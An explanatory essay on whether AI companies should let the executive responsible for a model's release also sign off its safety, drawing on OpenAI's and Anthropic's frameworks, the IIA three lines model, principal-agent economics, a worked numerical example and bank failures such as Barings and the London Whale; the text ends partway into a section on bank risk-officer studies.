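# When the executive who ships an AI system also signs off its safety

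## Sign-off, delivery and the three lines of risk control

Before an organisation releases something that can hurt people, such as an aircraft, a drug or an AI model, somebody has to declare it safe enough. Safety sign-off is that formal decision, or the recommendation on which it rests. Delivery authority is the responsibility for building and launching the system on time, with the power to order the launch. Some organisations keep the two jobs under different bosses. Others have a merged line, in which one executive holds both jobs or the person who signs off reports to the person who delivers. Banks, aircraft makers and space agencies faced this choice long before AI companies did. It became topical again in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive.

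### A week before launch

An imaginary AI company has a new model due out next Tuesday. The head of research built the model and is responsible for the release date, and the sales staff have already promised it to customers. A team of evaluators has spent a month testing whether the model can help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen and whether it can break into a company's network unaided. The head of safety turns the results into a report on what the model can do and whether the safeguards hold. A panel of senior staff reads the report and recommends release, release with conditions, or delay, and the chief executive decides. An evaluator who thinks the panel got it wrong may write to a committee of the board.

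On Wednesday the evaluators find that the filter for biology questions lets through about one in fifty cleverly disguised requests. A proper fix needs two more weeks. The head of safety has to state in writing whether the safeguards are adequate yet, and she knows the head of research would like her to say they are.

OpenAI and Anthropic use chains much like this one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still referred readers to that arrangement. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July 2026, subject experts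 draft a periodic risk report and colleagues look for its weak points. The chief executive then approves the report together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive charged with carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk.

### Reporting line, decision right, appeal route

An organisation chart shows the head of safety's reporting line, which settles who controls her pay, budget and chances of promotion. It does not settle who may approve or block the launch (the decision right) or whom she can turn to if someone overrules her (the appeal route). Arguments about where a safety team "sits" tend to confuse the three.

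People can hold different degrees of authority over a decision. *Who Has the D?*, a 2006 Harvard Business Review article, describes a scheme called RAPID, which separates those who recommend an action, those who must agree before it goes ahead, those who give input, those who decide and those who carry out the decision. If the head of safety must agree to a release, she has stop authority, which means she can hold it even when others want to go ahead. If she only gives input, the company can launch over her objection. OpenAI's advisory group has the weaker role, since the company's leadership can decide without it.

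The chart does not show how these powers combine. A head of safety could work for the head of research and still hold a veto, or work for the chief executive and have only a right to comment. Anthropic's appeal route is separate from the decision right. Its RSO approves release decisions, but staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to at least one executive who does not work for the RSO, and a report about the RSO's own conduct also reaches a board member. The channel is for breaches, so an evaluator who believes that everyone followed the policy but still reached the wrong answer about the biology filter has a weaker claim to use it.

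An economic argument for separating these roles comes from Fama and Jensen (1983). *Separation of Ownership and Control* splits every decision into four steps: initiating it, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the people involved and setting their rewards. Fama and Jensen called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". At the imaginary company, the head of research proposes the launch date and runs the launch, which is management. Sign-off is ratification, so it belongs to control. Separation in their sense requires only that no single person has exclusive rights of both kinds over the same decision. They cited a similar bookkeeping rule that the clerk who sends out the bills should not also record the customers' payments.

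The same theory supports merging the two roles in some small organisations. Detailed knowledge is hard to pass from one person to another, so where one or two people have nearly all of it, Fama and Jensen thought it efficient to let them both manage and control. They expected such people to own the firm as well, so that their bad decisions would cost them their own money. A sizeable AI company looks more like another of their examples, the research university, where knowledge is spread across many people and the case for separation is stronger. The theory also applies only partly to AI safety, because Fama and Jensen were concerned with protecting the people who own the profits. The victims of an unsafe model would mostly be strangers to the company, and giving the head of research shares would not make that person bear the victims' losses.

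### The three lines model

Risk managers have their own standard way of dividing these jobs, and it spread widely in finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association for auditors who work inside organisations, set it out in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013).

The first line is the managers who run operations. They own the risks their work creates and must correct what goes wrong. At the imaginary company, this means the head of research and the engineers, who are responsible for repairing the biology filter. They report up through senior management.

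The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality who set standards for the first line, monitor its performance and challenge it. The evaluators and the head of safety fit this description. Because second-line specialists also report mainly to management, the IIA said they have some independence from the managers they watch but "cannot offer truly independent analyses to governing bodies".

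The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. Auditors would check whether the evaluators tested the version about to ship, whether the panel saw the failed results, and whether anyone bypassed the process. They would not normally decide whether the filter is good enough. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates and override controls among the things such auditors could examine. The IIA placed the board and senior management above all three lines, as the people whom the lines serve.

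In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest when the three lines are separate and easy to identify. It allowed organisations, especially small ones, to combine lines in exceptional situations, provided that the board heard about the combination and its effects and the organisation considered separating the jobs later. Its example was an audit department that also runs risk management, which merges the second and third lines. It did not analyse the case of an executive who runs both delivery and safety.

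The IIA revised the model in 2020, dropping "defense" from the name and putting more weight on cooperation. It last updated the text in September 2024. In its 2013 paper, the IIA had already told the lines to share information, largely to avoid missed risks and duplicated work. The revision made cooperation one of six principles and widened its purpose to helping the organisation reach its goals as well as protecting it. The IIA wrote that "independence does not imply isolation" even for internal audit.

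The IIA now describes the lines as roles rather than parts of the organisation's structure, a less conspicuous change that matters more for release decisions. An organisation may blend or separate first and second line roles, and one person may hold both. The IIA no longer presumes against combining those two lines, but internal audit must stay independent of management. The IIA still cautions that second line members are never fully independent of management, however the organisation is structured.

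Neither version rests on much evidence. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, looked for studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found none of high quality, so the IIA's preferences are best read as professional judgement. Schuett also records a criticism that applies directly to the imaginary company, which is that second line staff may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Giving the head of safety a separate boss does not fix that, and could make it worse if the head of safety stops attending the meetings where engineers mention changes they have just made to the filter.

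### Four charts for one company

The imaginary company could arrange its two jobs in at least four ways. The last two columns give the position of each version of the model.

| Arrangement | Who signs, and for whom they work | Where sign-off and delivery meet | IIA, 2013 | IIA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive holds both jobs | The head of research signs the safety report | In one person | Exceptional cases only; the board should know | Accepts it |
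| Signer under deliverer | The head of safety signs and reports to the head of research | At the head of research | Unclear | Accepts it |
| Side by side | The head of safety signs and reports to the chief executive, as the head of research does | At the chief executive | The normal pattern | Accepts it |
| Side by side, with a line to the board | The head of safety reports to the chief executive and also to the board | At the chief executive, but the board hears from the signer directly | Notes it for compliance staff in some sectors | "Fully consistent" with the model |

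The "unclear" comes from a gap in the 2013 text. The IIA wrote that the second line reports primarily to management but did not specify which managers. Its diagram shows operational managers and risk specialists side by side, with senior management above both. A head of safety who reports to the head of research therefore matches the wording but not the diagram. This is also the arrangement that outsiders can most easily mistake for a separate second line, because the company can point to a safety team with its own name, staff and leader.

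Under the 2020 text, a company can adopt any of the four and correctly say it follows the three lines model. The revision treats some as more independent than others. It suggests that an organisation wanting more distance between the lines can make its risk specialists answer primarily to the board, and notes that the law requires this at some regulated financial institutions, but it leaves the choice to management and the board. Guidance written for AI tends to be stricter. Schuett proposed a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) calls for separate management of development and testing.

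The three lines model does bar an auditor from signing off a release and later auditing that sign-off. Internal auditors must not vouch for work they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the board wants an independent opinion on that work, it has to get one from a qualified outsider.

The first line makes decisions, while the second line advises and challenges. A head of safety who can block a launch is making a decision, so this power makes her a stronger reviewer but also makes her look more like a first line manager. Schuett drew the same boundary for company lawyers, counting them as second line only if they support the first line without making decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell which of the two lines Anthropic's RSO belongs to.

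### Where the lines meet

In every company, sign-off and delivery meet at or below the chief executive, who answers for both the launch and its safety. Even in the side-by-side arrangement, the chief executive ends up weighing the filter against the launch date. Companies differ in how far down the lines meet, and this affects which disagreements reach the chief executive. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive can give her own account of the filter question, but if she reports to the head of research, the two of them can settle it first and send the chief executive a single recommendation.

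Delegation can give one executive below the chief executive responsibility for both delivery and safety sign-off, without any change to the organization chart. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive name another person to make the final decision on a release. If a chief executive with that power named the head of research, a company that normally separates the two roles would combine them for that launch.

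The board sits above the chief executive, and Fama and Jensen called it the "top-level court of appeals". They argued that the board has to hear from several top managers, and expected that in practice a company could dismiss those managers only with the board's consent, which would protect them from reprisals by their colleagues. By that reasoning, direct access to the board is more useful to the head of safety if the board must also approve her dismissal. She is unlikely to have that protection if she sits two levels down, under the head of research.

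Boards have weaknesses too. The chief executive is usually the main channel between management and the board, and the IIA notes that in some countries the chief executive may also chair it. Schuett points out that directors from outside the company work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. A board may also be informed after the decision, as Anthropic's normally is when its chief executive and RSO approve a risk report. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. At the imaginary company, the board can still hold the launch if it hears about the filter on Thursday, but by the following Wednesday it can only ask the company to withdraw a model that customers are already using.

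## How a shared boss changes a release decision

When the head of safety has to settle the filter question with her own boss, the head of research, their conversation can favour a Tuesday launch even if both act in good faith. It can also go better than a formal exchange between two departments, because the head of research knows the AI model well and can assign engineers to the filter the same afternoon. Economists have modelled both effects, mostly for teachers, traders and government ministries, and their results depend heavily on what an employer can measure and reward.

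### Rewards for shipping and rewards for caution

Everyone at the company can see whether the AI model ships on Tuesday. If a two-week delay prevents an attack, nobody can prove that it did. Carelessness is nearly as hard to see, since an AI model with a 12% chance of causing serious harm will most likely cause none. The company can therefore reward the head of research for launches far more easily than for preventing harm.

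Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how to pay someone who has one task of each kind. They assumed that the employee chooses how to divide attention between the tasks, dislikes risk, and will do some work for a flat wage. The employer pays a wage plus a commission on measured performance. If the employer can measure task 1 (imperfectly) but not task 2, the best commission on task 1 is

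α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here, task 1 is shipping and task 2 is safety. B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more attention to each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder each task becomes when the employee gives more attention to the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how much harder each becomes as it gets more attention itself. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The more valuable the safety work is, and the more it competes with shipping for the same hours, the smaller the bonus for shipping should be, and it can even fall below zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in the special case where the product is worthless without the unmeasured work, a flat wage is best even for an employee who does not mind risk.

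A flat salary would not make the head of research fully neutral, because they may own shares and their reputation grows with each release. Tirole (1993) argued in *The Internal Organization of Government* that career prospects matter a lot where formal incentives are weak, as in much of the civil service. Officials in that position tend to pursue whatever mission their careers reward, and pursuing a single goal may serve them better than balancing several. An executive responsible for both release and safety could easily become known for launches rather than for safety.

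Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy was to divide the work. In their model, even when two employees are identical, one gets the hard-to-measure tasks and the other gets the easy-to-measure tasks, along with stronger bonuses and more work. On that reasoning, the head of research can have a launch bonus so long as somebody else signs off safety. But that person's pay must be separate too, because a head of safety whose bonus also depends on the launch has much the same reason to approve it.

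### The reviewer's career and budget

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's *Financial Risk Management* examines how a reviewer's pay can undo her independence. In the paper's model, a trader proposes one of two investments and a risk manager approves or rejects it. Before any news arrives, the two investments are worth the same on average, but the riskier one gains more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. A public signal then indicates, with accuracy p, which one will succeed. The trader and the risk manager both earn something from a success and lose nothing from a failure. Approval also has a cost, because it uses capital that other traders could have used, and the risk manager learns this cost only after the trader has chosen.

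The trader would always like the riskier investment. When the signal favours the safer one, she proposes it only if

p × F(p × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − p) × F((1 − p) × h₁) × g₁

Here g₁ is the trader's reward if the riskier investment succeeds, and g₂ is the reward if the safer one does. The risk manager's corresponding rewards are h₁ and h₂, and F gives the chance of approval. In effect, the trader chooses between a safer investment that will probably be approved but pays a modest bonus and a riskier one that pays a large bonus but is less likely to be approved.

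If all costs of approval, up to some maximum, are equally likely, the condition reduces to (g₁/g₂) × (h₁/h₂) < (p/(1 − p))². With a signal that is right 75% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. A trader who earns four times as much from the riskier investment will still follow the signal if the risk manager earns the same either way, because 4 is less than 9. If the risk manager earns three times as much from the riskier investment, the product is 12 and the trader ignores the signal. Paying the risk manager more for the riskier investment weakens the trader's incentive to follow the signal exactly as much as raising the trader's own pay for that investment by the same factor.

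Independence also fails more easily in this model when the risky investment gets riskier or the signal gets noisier. It can also fail when the trader can offer a side benefit, such as a future job on the trading floor. Landier and colleagues point to Société Générale, the French bank where a trader's hidden bets led to a loss of about €5 billion in 2008. The bank's inquiry described collusion by an employee who handled the trader's transactions but worked outside the trading desk, so having separate departments did not prevent the collusion.

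The head of research does not need a side deal to influence a subordinate whose promotion and budget already depend on the reporting line. Both of them know this when she describes the filter on Wednesday. In a company survey, some Boeing employees who certified aircraft reported undue pressure.

### Who looks for bad news

In the trading model, everyone sees the signal without having to search for it. At an AI company, someone has to find the evidence, and a shared boss can affect how hard people look. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two investigators assigned to opposite sides can search more thoroughly than one asked to be fair to both.

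Tirole's earlier lecture gives a simple version of the algebra. It has three possible decisions, which for an AI company might be full release, limited release and no release. An investigator can look for evidence in favour of full release, evidence against any release, or both. Each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. If the searches find evidence on only one side, the company follows it. If they find evidence on both sides or neither, the company chooses limited release. Nobody can forge or hide evidence. The important restriction is that the employer can reward only the final decision, because the quality of the evidence is too hard to write into a contract.

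Suppose one investigator does everything and earns a bonus of a for one extreme decision and b for the other, where a is at least as large as b. After searching for evidence that would earn a, the investigator considers searching the other way. That adds, before the cost K,

x × [(1 − x) × b − x × a]

The investigator earns b for new evidence if the first search found nothing, but loses a if it found something, because the new evidence cancels it. When x is above one half, the total is negative, and no bonuses will get one person to search both ways. Two people will do it if each receives K/(x(1 − x)) when their own side wins. With x at 0.6 and K at 1, that bonus is about 4.2, and each side wins 24% of the time, so the expected payment just covers the cost of searching.

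An executive responsible for both the launch and its safety resembles Tirole's single investigator, because finding a serious flaw wipes out the value of months spent building the case for release. The case for using two investigators weakens if the company can reward evidence directly. Tirole noted that one investigator paid K/x for each finding would do as well as two. AI companies can partly do this. For example, they can record and pay for a working method of getting past the biology filter, whatever they decide about the release. Tirole also assumed that whoever decides will use the evidence well, and called that a strong assumption. It seems especially strong if the head of research decides, having already promised a release date.

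Reviewers may also stop looking once they expect to lose. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) extends the advocates model to two rounds of searching. If one side finds evidence in the first round, the best the other can get is a compromise. An investigator who earns nothing from a compromise then has no reason to continue. To keep both sides searching, the employer has to pay K/x̂ for a compromise and twice that for an outright win, where x̂ is the chance of finding evidence in the second round. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a launch is practically settled could still win a restriction on biology questions. If her boss counts that as obstruction, she will probably not look for a second flaw in the filter, and her boss may take her silence for agreement.

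Findings can also come to sound less serious as they are passed up to the chief executive. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2022) lists poor communication of risk assessments as a failure distinct from measuring the risk wrongly. The evaluators' finding that one disguised request in fifty gets past the filter might become "the filter stops 98% of disguised requests" in the head of research's summary, and "safeguards tested and performing well" in the chief executive's briefing. The chief executive would then not know there was a decision to make, even though no one had lied.

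### The case for one boss

Evaluators who belong to the research organisation can test an AI model while it is still in training, when a change may take a day rather than delay the launch. They also hear about problems that nobody has written down yet. Beniers and colleagues found an advantage in having one side complete its case before the other starts checking it. The employer can then base the checker's reward on what the first side found, and so pays less for the search. But this process either takes longer or produces less information, and a company that gives its evaluators one month is likely to get less information.

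A separate reviewer can also reduce goodwill within the company. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an informed decision maker who selects a project and an implementer who carries it out, each with personal preferences about the project. Disagreement between them encourages the decision maker to rely on objective information and makes the choice more credible, but it may also reduce the implementer's motivation. For example, engineers may be less motivated to build and maintain a filter that the head of safety requires but they consider pointless.

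A reviewer can only hold the launch, while the head of research controls the engineers, computing time and schedule needed to repair the filter. Some work also serves both shipping and safety. Cleaner training data might make an AI model more useful and its dangerous answers easier to block. C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is then negative, and a stronger reward for shipping helps safety too. They also warned that an employer cannot always separate quality from output, so their neat division of jobs overstates what a real company can do.

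Yet a sensible boss with full authority can weaken the incentive to get things right the first time. Tirole illustrated this with a public enterprise whose investment runs over budget. Once the first instalment is spent, a government that cares about overall welfare will finish the project whenever the remaining benefit exceeds the remaining cost. The managers know this in advance, so they have less reason to control spending. Tirole's solution was to pass control to a stricter finance ministry when costs run over. For this to work, the prime minister must not routinely overrule the ministry, because doing so would bring back the single boss. Similarly, engineers who expect the head of research to accept a small leak a week before launch have less reason to test the filter in March.

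Supporters of merging the roles also want one person to be accountable. Holmstrom and Milgrom partly support this by proving that, in their model, two people should never share responsibility for the same task. But that result doesn't require the same person to handle both shipping and safety sign-off, and their next result assigns easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (2007) offers a similar compromise for committees. In its model, decisions are often better when one leader makes them than when the members vote, partly because members waste less time on self-serving argument. Decisions may improve further if someone other than the leader runs the discussion, so that members have a guaranteed right to speak.

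The best recent argument for a single executive concerns whom the board appoints. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides one resource between two activities, such as profit and social impact, and knows more than the board about how productive each is. The job can't be split between two people because there is only one decision to make. If the board can measure profit well but impact badly, its best choice may be a manager who cares more about impact than the board does. The board can then offer strong profit incentives, because the manager's concern for impact keeps them from neglecting it.

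At an AI company, this would mean choosing a head of research who worries about safety more than the directors do, and paying that person well for launches. It is hard to tell who really worries. Chaigneau and colleagues found that when the board cannot observe managers' preferences, managers exaggerate them under some conditions through costly public gestures. A preference that is too strong also costs the company more than it brings in.

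### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two arrangements. A launch brings the company a gain of 10 and a serious harm brings a loss of 200, so the company should launch only if the chance of harm is below 5%. The executive in charge of both launch and safety feels the full gain but only a quarter of the loss, or 50, and so will launch at any chance of harm up to 20%. Of the company's AI models, 80% have a 2% chance of causing harm and 20% have a 12% chance, and the executive knows which models are in each group.

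Launching an AI model brings in 10. The expected harm is 4 for one of the safer models, a net gain of 6, and 24 for one of the riskier ones, a net loss of 14. The executive launches them all, because even a 12% chance of harm feels to the executive like a loss of only 6 against a gain of 10. An independent reviewer knows less than the executive, but she classifies each model correctly 85% of the time and blocks every one she judges risky.

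| Who controls release | Safer AI models launched, of 80 | Riskier AI models launched, of 20 | Average gain per AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | 80 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Independent reviewer, 85% accurate | 68 | 3 | 3.66 |
| Perfect review | 80 | 0 | 4.8 |

The reviewer does better than the executive despite knowing less. She blocks 12 good launches, which loses 72, and 17 bad ones, which prevents a loss of 238. If she could only advise the executive, the average would stay at 2.0, because the executive already has better information and applies a different threshold.

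For a reviewer with accuracy q, the average gain is 4.8q − 2.8(1 − q), or 7.6q − 2.8, which equals the executive's 2.0 when q is about 63%. At that accuracy, the AI models she objects to carry an average 5% chance of harm, exactly the company's limit. If she is less accurate, those models are still worth launching on average, and a chief executive who cared about the full cost would be right to overrule her. At 85% accuracy, the models she objects to carry an average risk of nearly 8%, and the chief executive should back her.

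Both arrangements could be improved. An executive who felt 42% of the harm instead of 25% would hold back every risky AI model and reach the perfect score of 4.8 without a reviewer. Alternatively, the reviewer could keep her power to block releases while the head of research shows the chief executive evidence of her mistakes. If the chief executive then reversed all 12 of her false alarms and none of her correct objections, the average would rise to 4.38. Release decisions would then draw on much of the executive's knowledge without the reviewer having to report to the executive.

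The cost of 200 covers only the company's own losses. If each harm also cost outsiders 200, launching everything would lose an average of 6.0 per AI model, and launching nothing would be better. The reviewer's approvals would then need as much scrutiny as her objections. She would have to be right about 83% of the time for her approval to justify a launch, and at 85% the gain would be only 0.22.

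She might also be too cautious, since a reviewer who takes the blame for every harm and gets no credit for a launch has good reason to refuse. If she blocked every risky AI model and 60% of the safer ones, the average gain would be 1.92, slightly worse than having no reviewer. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of Dewatripont and Tirole's work, concludes that partisan investigators cost less to hire than impartial ones. That is a reason to let a cautious reviewer argue her case, but not necessarily to let her make the final decision.

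A single average cannot capture how behaviour would change over repeated launches. Engineers who expect a strict review may build safer AI models from the start. The company would be slow to learn whether its reviewer was any good, because it never finds out whether a blocked AI model would have caused harm. Competitors can also create time pressure. In *Risk Management Failures*, Bouvard and Lee (2016) modelled financial firms racing for the same trades and found that this pressure can lead them all to abandon risk management, even though each acts rationally and together they end up worse off. Moving the reviewer to another department would not remove the pressure, because the chief executive faces it too.

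The example also leaves out the option of fixing a fault. Suppose engineers could cut a risky AI model's chance of harm from 12% to 2% at a cost of 3, all of which the executive feels. The executive would approve the repair, because it reduces the harm they feel by 5, and the company's average would rise to 5.4, above what perfect review achieves by blocking alone. If the repair cost 5.5, the company would still gain a little by fixing and launching the AI model rather than shelving it, but the executive would ship it unrepaired unless somebody else could stop the launch.

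## Banks: where the three lines came from and whether independence paid

Evidence from banks can test this reasoning. When a large bank fails or loses billions, a public inquiry usually identifies who could have stopped the trades. There are also enough banks for economists to compare those with and without powerful risk officers.

### Barings and its back office

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trades by one employee, Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of a Singapore subsidiary. His job was to exploit small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, buying on one and selling on the other so that the bank would lose little whichever way prices moved. Instead he spent two and a half years betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices.

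In a trading firm, the front office makes trades, and the back office confirms them with the other party, records them and moves the money. If different people run the two offices, a trader who wants to hide a loss needs an accomplice. At Barings, Leeson ran both. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the British inquiry, he could therefore trade without permission, alter the records and hide the losses in secret accounts. Barings had broken the old bookkeeping rule on bills and payments that Fama and Jensen cited.

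Barings' hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, and closing the remaining positions took the total to £927 million. A quarter of the loss arose on a single day. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million.

Internal audit had spotted the weakness in August 1994. Hansard (1995), the official record of the British Parliament, records the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, telling MPs that the auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson and that Barings failed to do so. Internal audit, the third line of the later model, did its job, but it could only recommend. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that the loss at the end of 1994 might not have brought the bank down, so Barings had months to act on the advice.

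Leeson nominally reported through several lines of management in Barings' matrix structure, and the inquiry found that this left nobody with ultimate responsibility for watching him. Clarke told MPs that no one at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994. Some staff had doubts. The Independent reported that the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, suggested another visit to Singapore in November 1994 and pressed for it again in January, but the visit never took place. London also wanted to send an executive there in a combined treasury and risk role, but the executive declined to move.

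Senior managers also had reasons not to look closely at Leeson's trading. At one point they acknowledged that his supposedly low-risk trades produced over 60% of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives business. Barings appeared to be lending clients more than £300 million to trade, secured by about £31 million of collateral, and nobody independent checked the requests for cash. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after bonuses of the same amount, but they left out £185 million of losses, which would have wiped out the bonus pool if anyone had exposed them.

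The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) described clear segregation of duties as fundamental to any control system and called for independent risk management for every business activity. It also told top managers and audit committees to quickly resolve the weaknesses that auditors report to them. Leeson's fraud makes Barings an extreme case of a merged line, since most executives who hold both jobs don't forge records. But the failure to act on the audit involved no fraud.

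### The London Whale

By the 2000s large banks had added departments of risk specialists to the old split between front and back office, and many described the result as three lines of defence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international standards, included the scheme in its 2011 guidance on operational risk. A year later JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on a single portfolio, although it had risk officers, loss limits and a separate team for checking risk models.

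*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines trading at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. The office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Some of its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The face value of their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move the market.

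The unit had its own second line on paper, but its senior risk officer, Peter Weiland, reported to Ina Drew, who ran the unit, and had only a weaker "dotted line" to the bank's chief risk officer. In the terms used for the imaginary AI company, Weiland was the signer and Drew the deliverer. Early in 2012 Irvin Goldman, who had previously worked on strategy for Drew, became the unit's risk chief, above Weiland. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the unit's risk committee had met only three times in 2011, without regular members from outside the unit.

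The bank had set limits on several measures of the portfolio's risk, and the unit breached them more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. One limit applied to the amount the portfolio would gain or lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded that limit by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April. A breach was supposed to make someone cut the position or justify it, but managers and risk staff questioned the measures, raised limits or let the breaches continue. Drew did not order the traders to stop trading until 23 March.

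Value at risk (VaR) was the measure senior executives watched most closely. JPMorgan's version estimated the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In mid-January the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new VaR model, and its measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million although its trades had not changed. The switch ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more.

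The new model had been in preparation since 2011, so it was more than a trick to escape the limit. Its flaws were still serious. The developer worked on the trading side and had never built a VaR model before. The calculation ran through spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula contained a simple mistake. To measure how much a default rate had moved, it should have computed

(new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates

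but it divided by the sum of the two rates. The sum is twice the average, so every movement looked half as big as it was, which lowered the estimated risk. JPMorgan's model reviewers sat outside the investment office, but the task force found signs that they had hurried under pressure from the unit and may have overlooked problems as a result. In May the bank dropped the model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

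Another of the bank's risk measures had come much closer to the actual loss. Early in 2012 it showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and Weiland dismissed the result as "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan was large enough to absorb the loss and still made a profit for the year.

Drew's control over the risk officers can only partly explain why they did not force action on the breaches. Reports of the breaches also reached risk managers outside her unit, and the bank's chief executive personally approved the higher limit. A risk officer with a separate boss could have complained to someone other than Drew, but this would have helped only if that person was more willing to act than JPMorgan's top managers were. The model reviewers already had a separate boss, and they still approved the model.

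### What supervisors ask of a chief risk officer

The Basel Committee's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2015) sets out what a chief risk officer needs to resist pressure from the business. She should have no management or financial responsibility for any business line that earns revenue. Formal reporting lines may vary, but she should report to the board or its risk committee, with direct access and the ability to meet directors without executives present. The board or its risk committee should approve her appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If she is removed, the bank should announce it publicly and explain the reasons to its supervisor.

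The committee also objects to "dual hatting", in which the chief operating officer, finance chief or another senior manager also serves as chief risk officer. It allows this at small banks that cannot afford separate people, provided the combined jobs are compatible and checks and balances remain. Its principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The company must also pay this officer in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further in its 2014 guidelines on "heightened standards". Under these guidelines, risk management counts as independent only if the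 board or its risk committee approves the hiring, removal and pay of the risk chief, who must sit one level below the chief executive and have unrestricted access to the board. Independence also requires that "no front line unit executive oversees any independent risk management unit."

That condition rules out the merged line. A bank under the guidelines could not place its risk chief under the head of trading and compensate with a generous right of appeal. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem. The guidelines originally covered national banks with assets of at least $50 billion. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the very largest banks covered.

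US supervisors have meanwhile loosened their approach to who checks models, a job that went wrong at JPMorgan. For fifteen years the standard reference was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. It advised that models should generally be validated by people who neither build nor use them and have no stake in whether they pass. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced that letter with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued the same text to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

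The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Their guidance still calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It also says banks should manage conflicts of interest, such as mismatched incentives between model developers and validators. But a bank now has more freedom to decide how independent its validators should be and where to place them.

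The London Whale case partly supports this change of emphasis, because the reviewers' position in the organization did not make their review rigorous. It also shows the risk of the change, since a validator who worked for the trading desk would have faced even more pressure than JPMorgan's reviewers did and had fewer people to turn to. The new guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before anyone has validated it, as long as the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations, tells the people affected, and considers controls such as limits on its use.

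The guidance is not binding, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also excluded generative and agentic AI, describing these systems as novel and rapidly evolving, so a bank that deploys a chatbot must work out suitable controls from its own risk practices.

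### Did stronger risk officers go with safer banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies. They built a risk management index from hand-collected data on how each company organised its risk function. The data included whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person ranked among the senior executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

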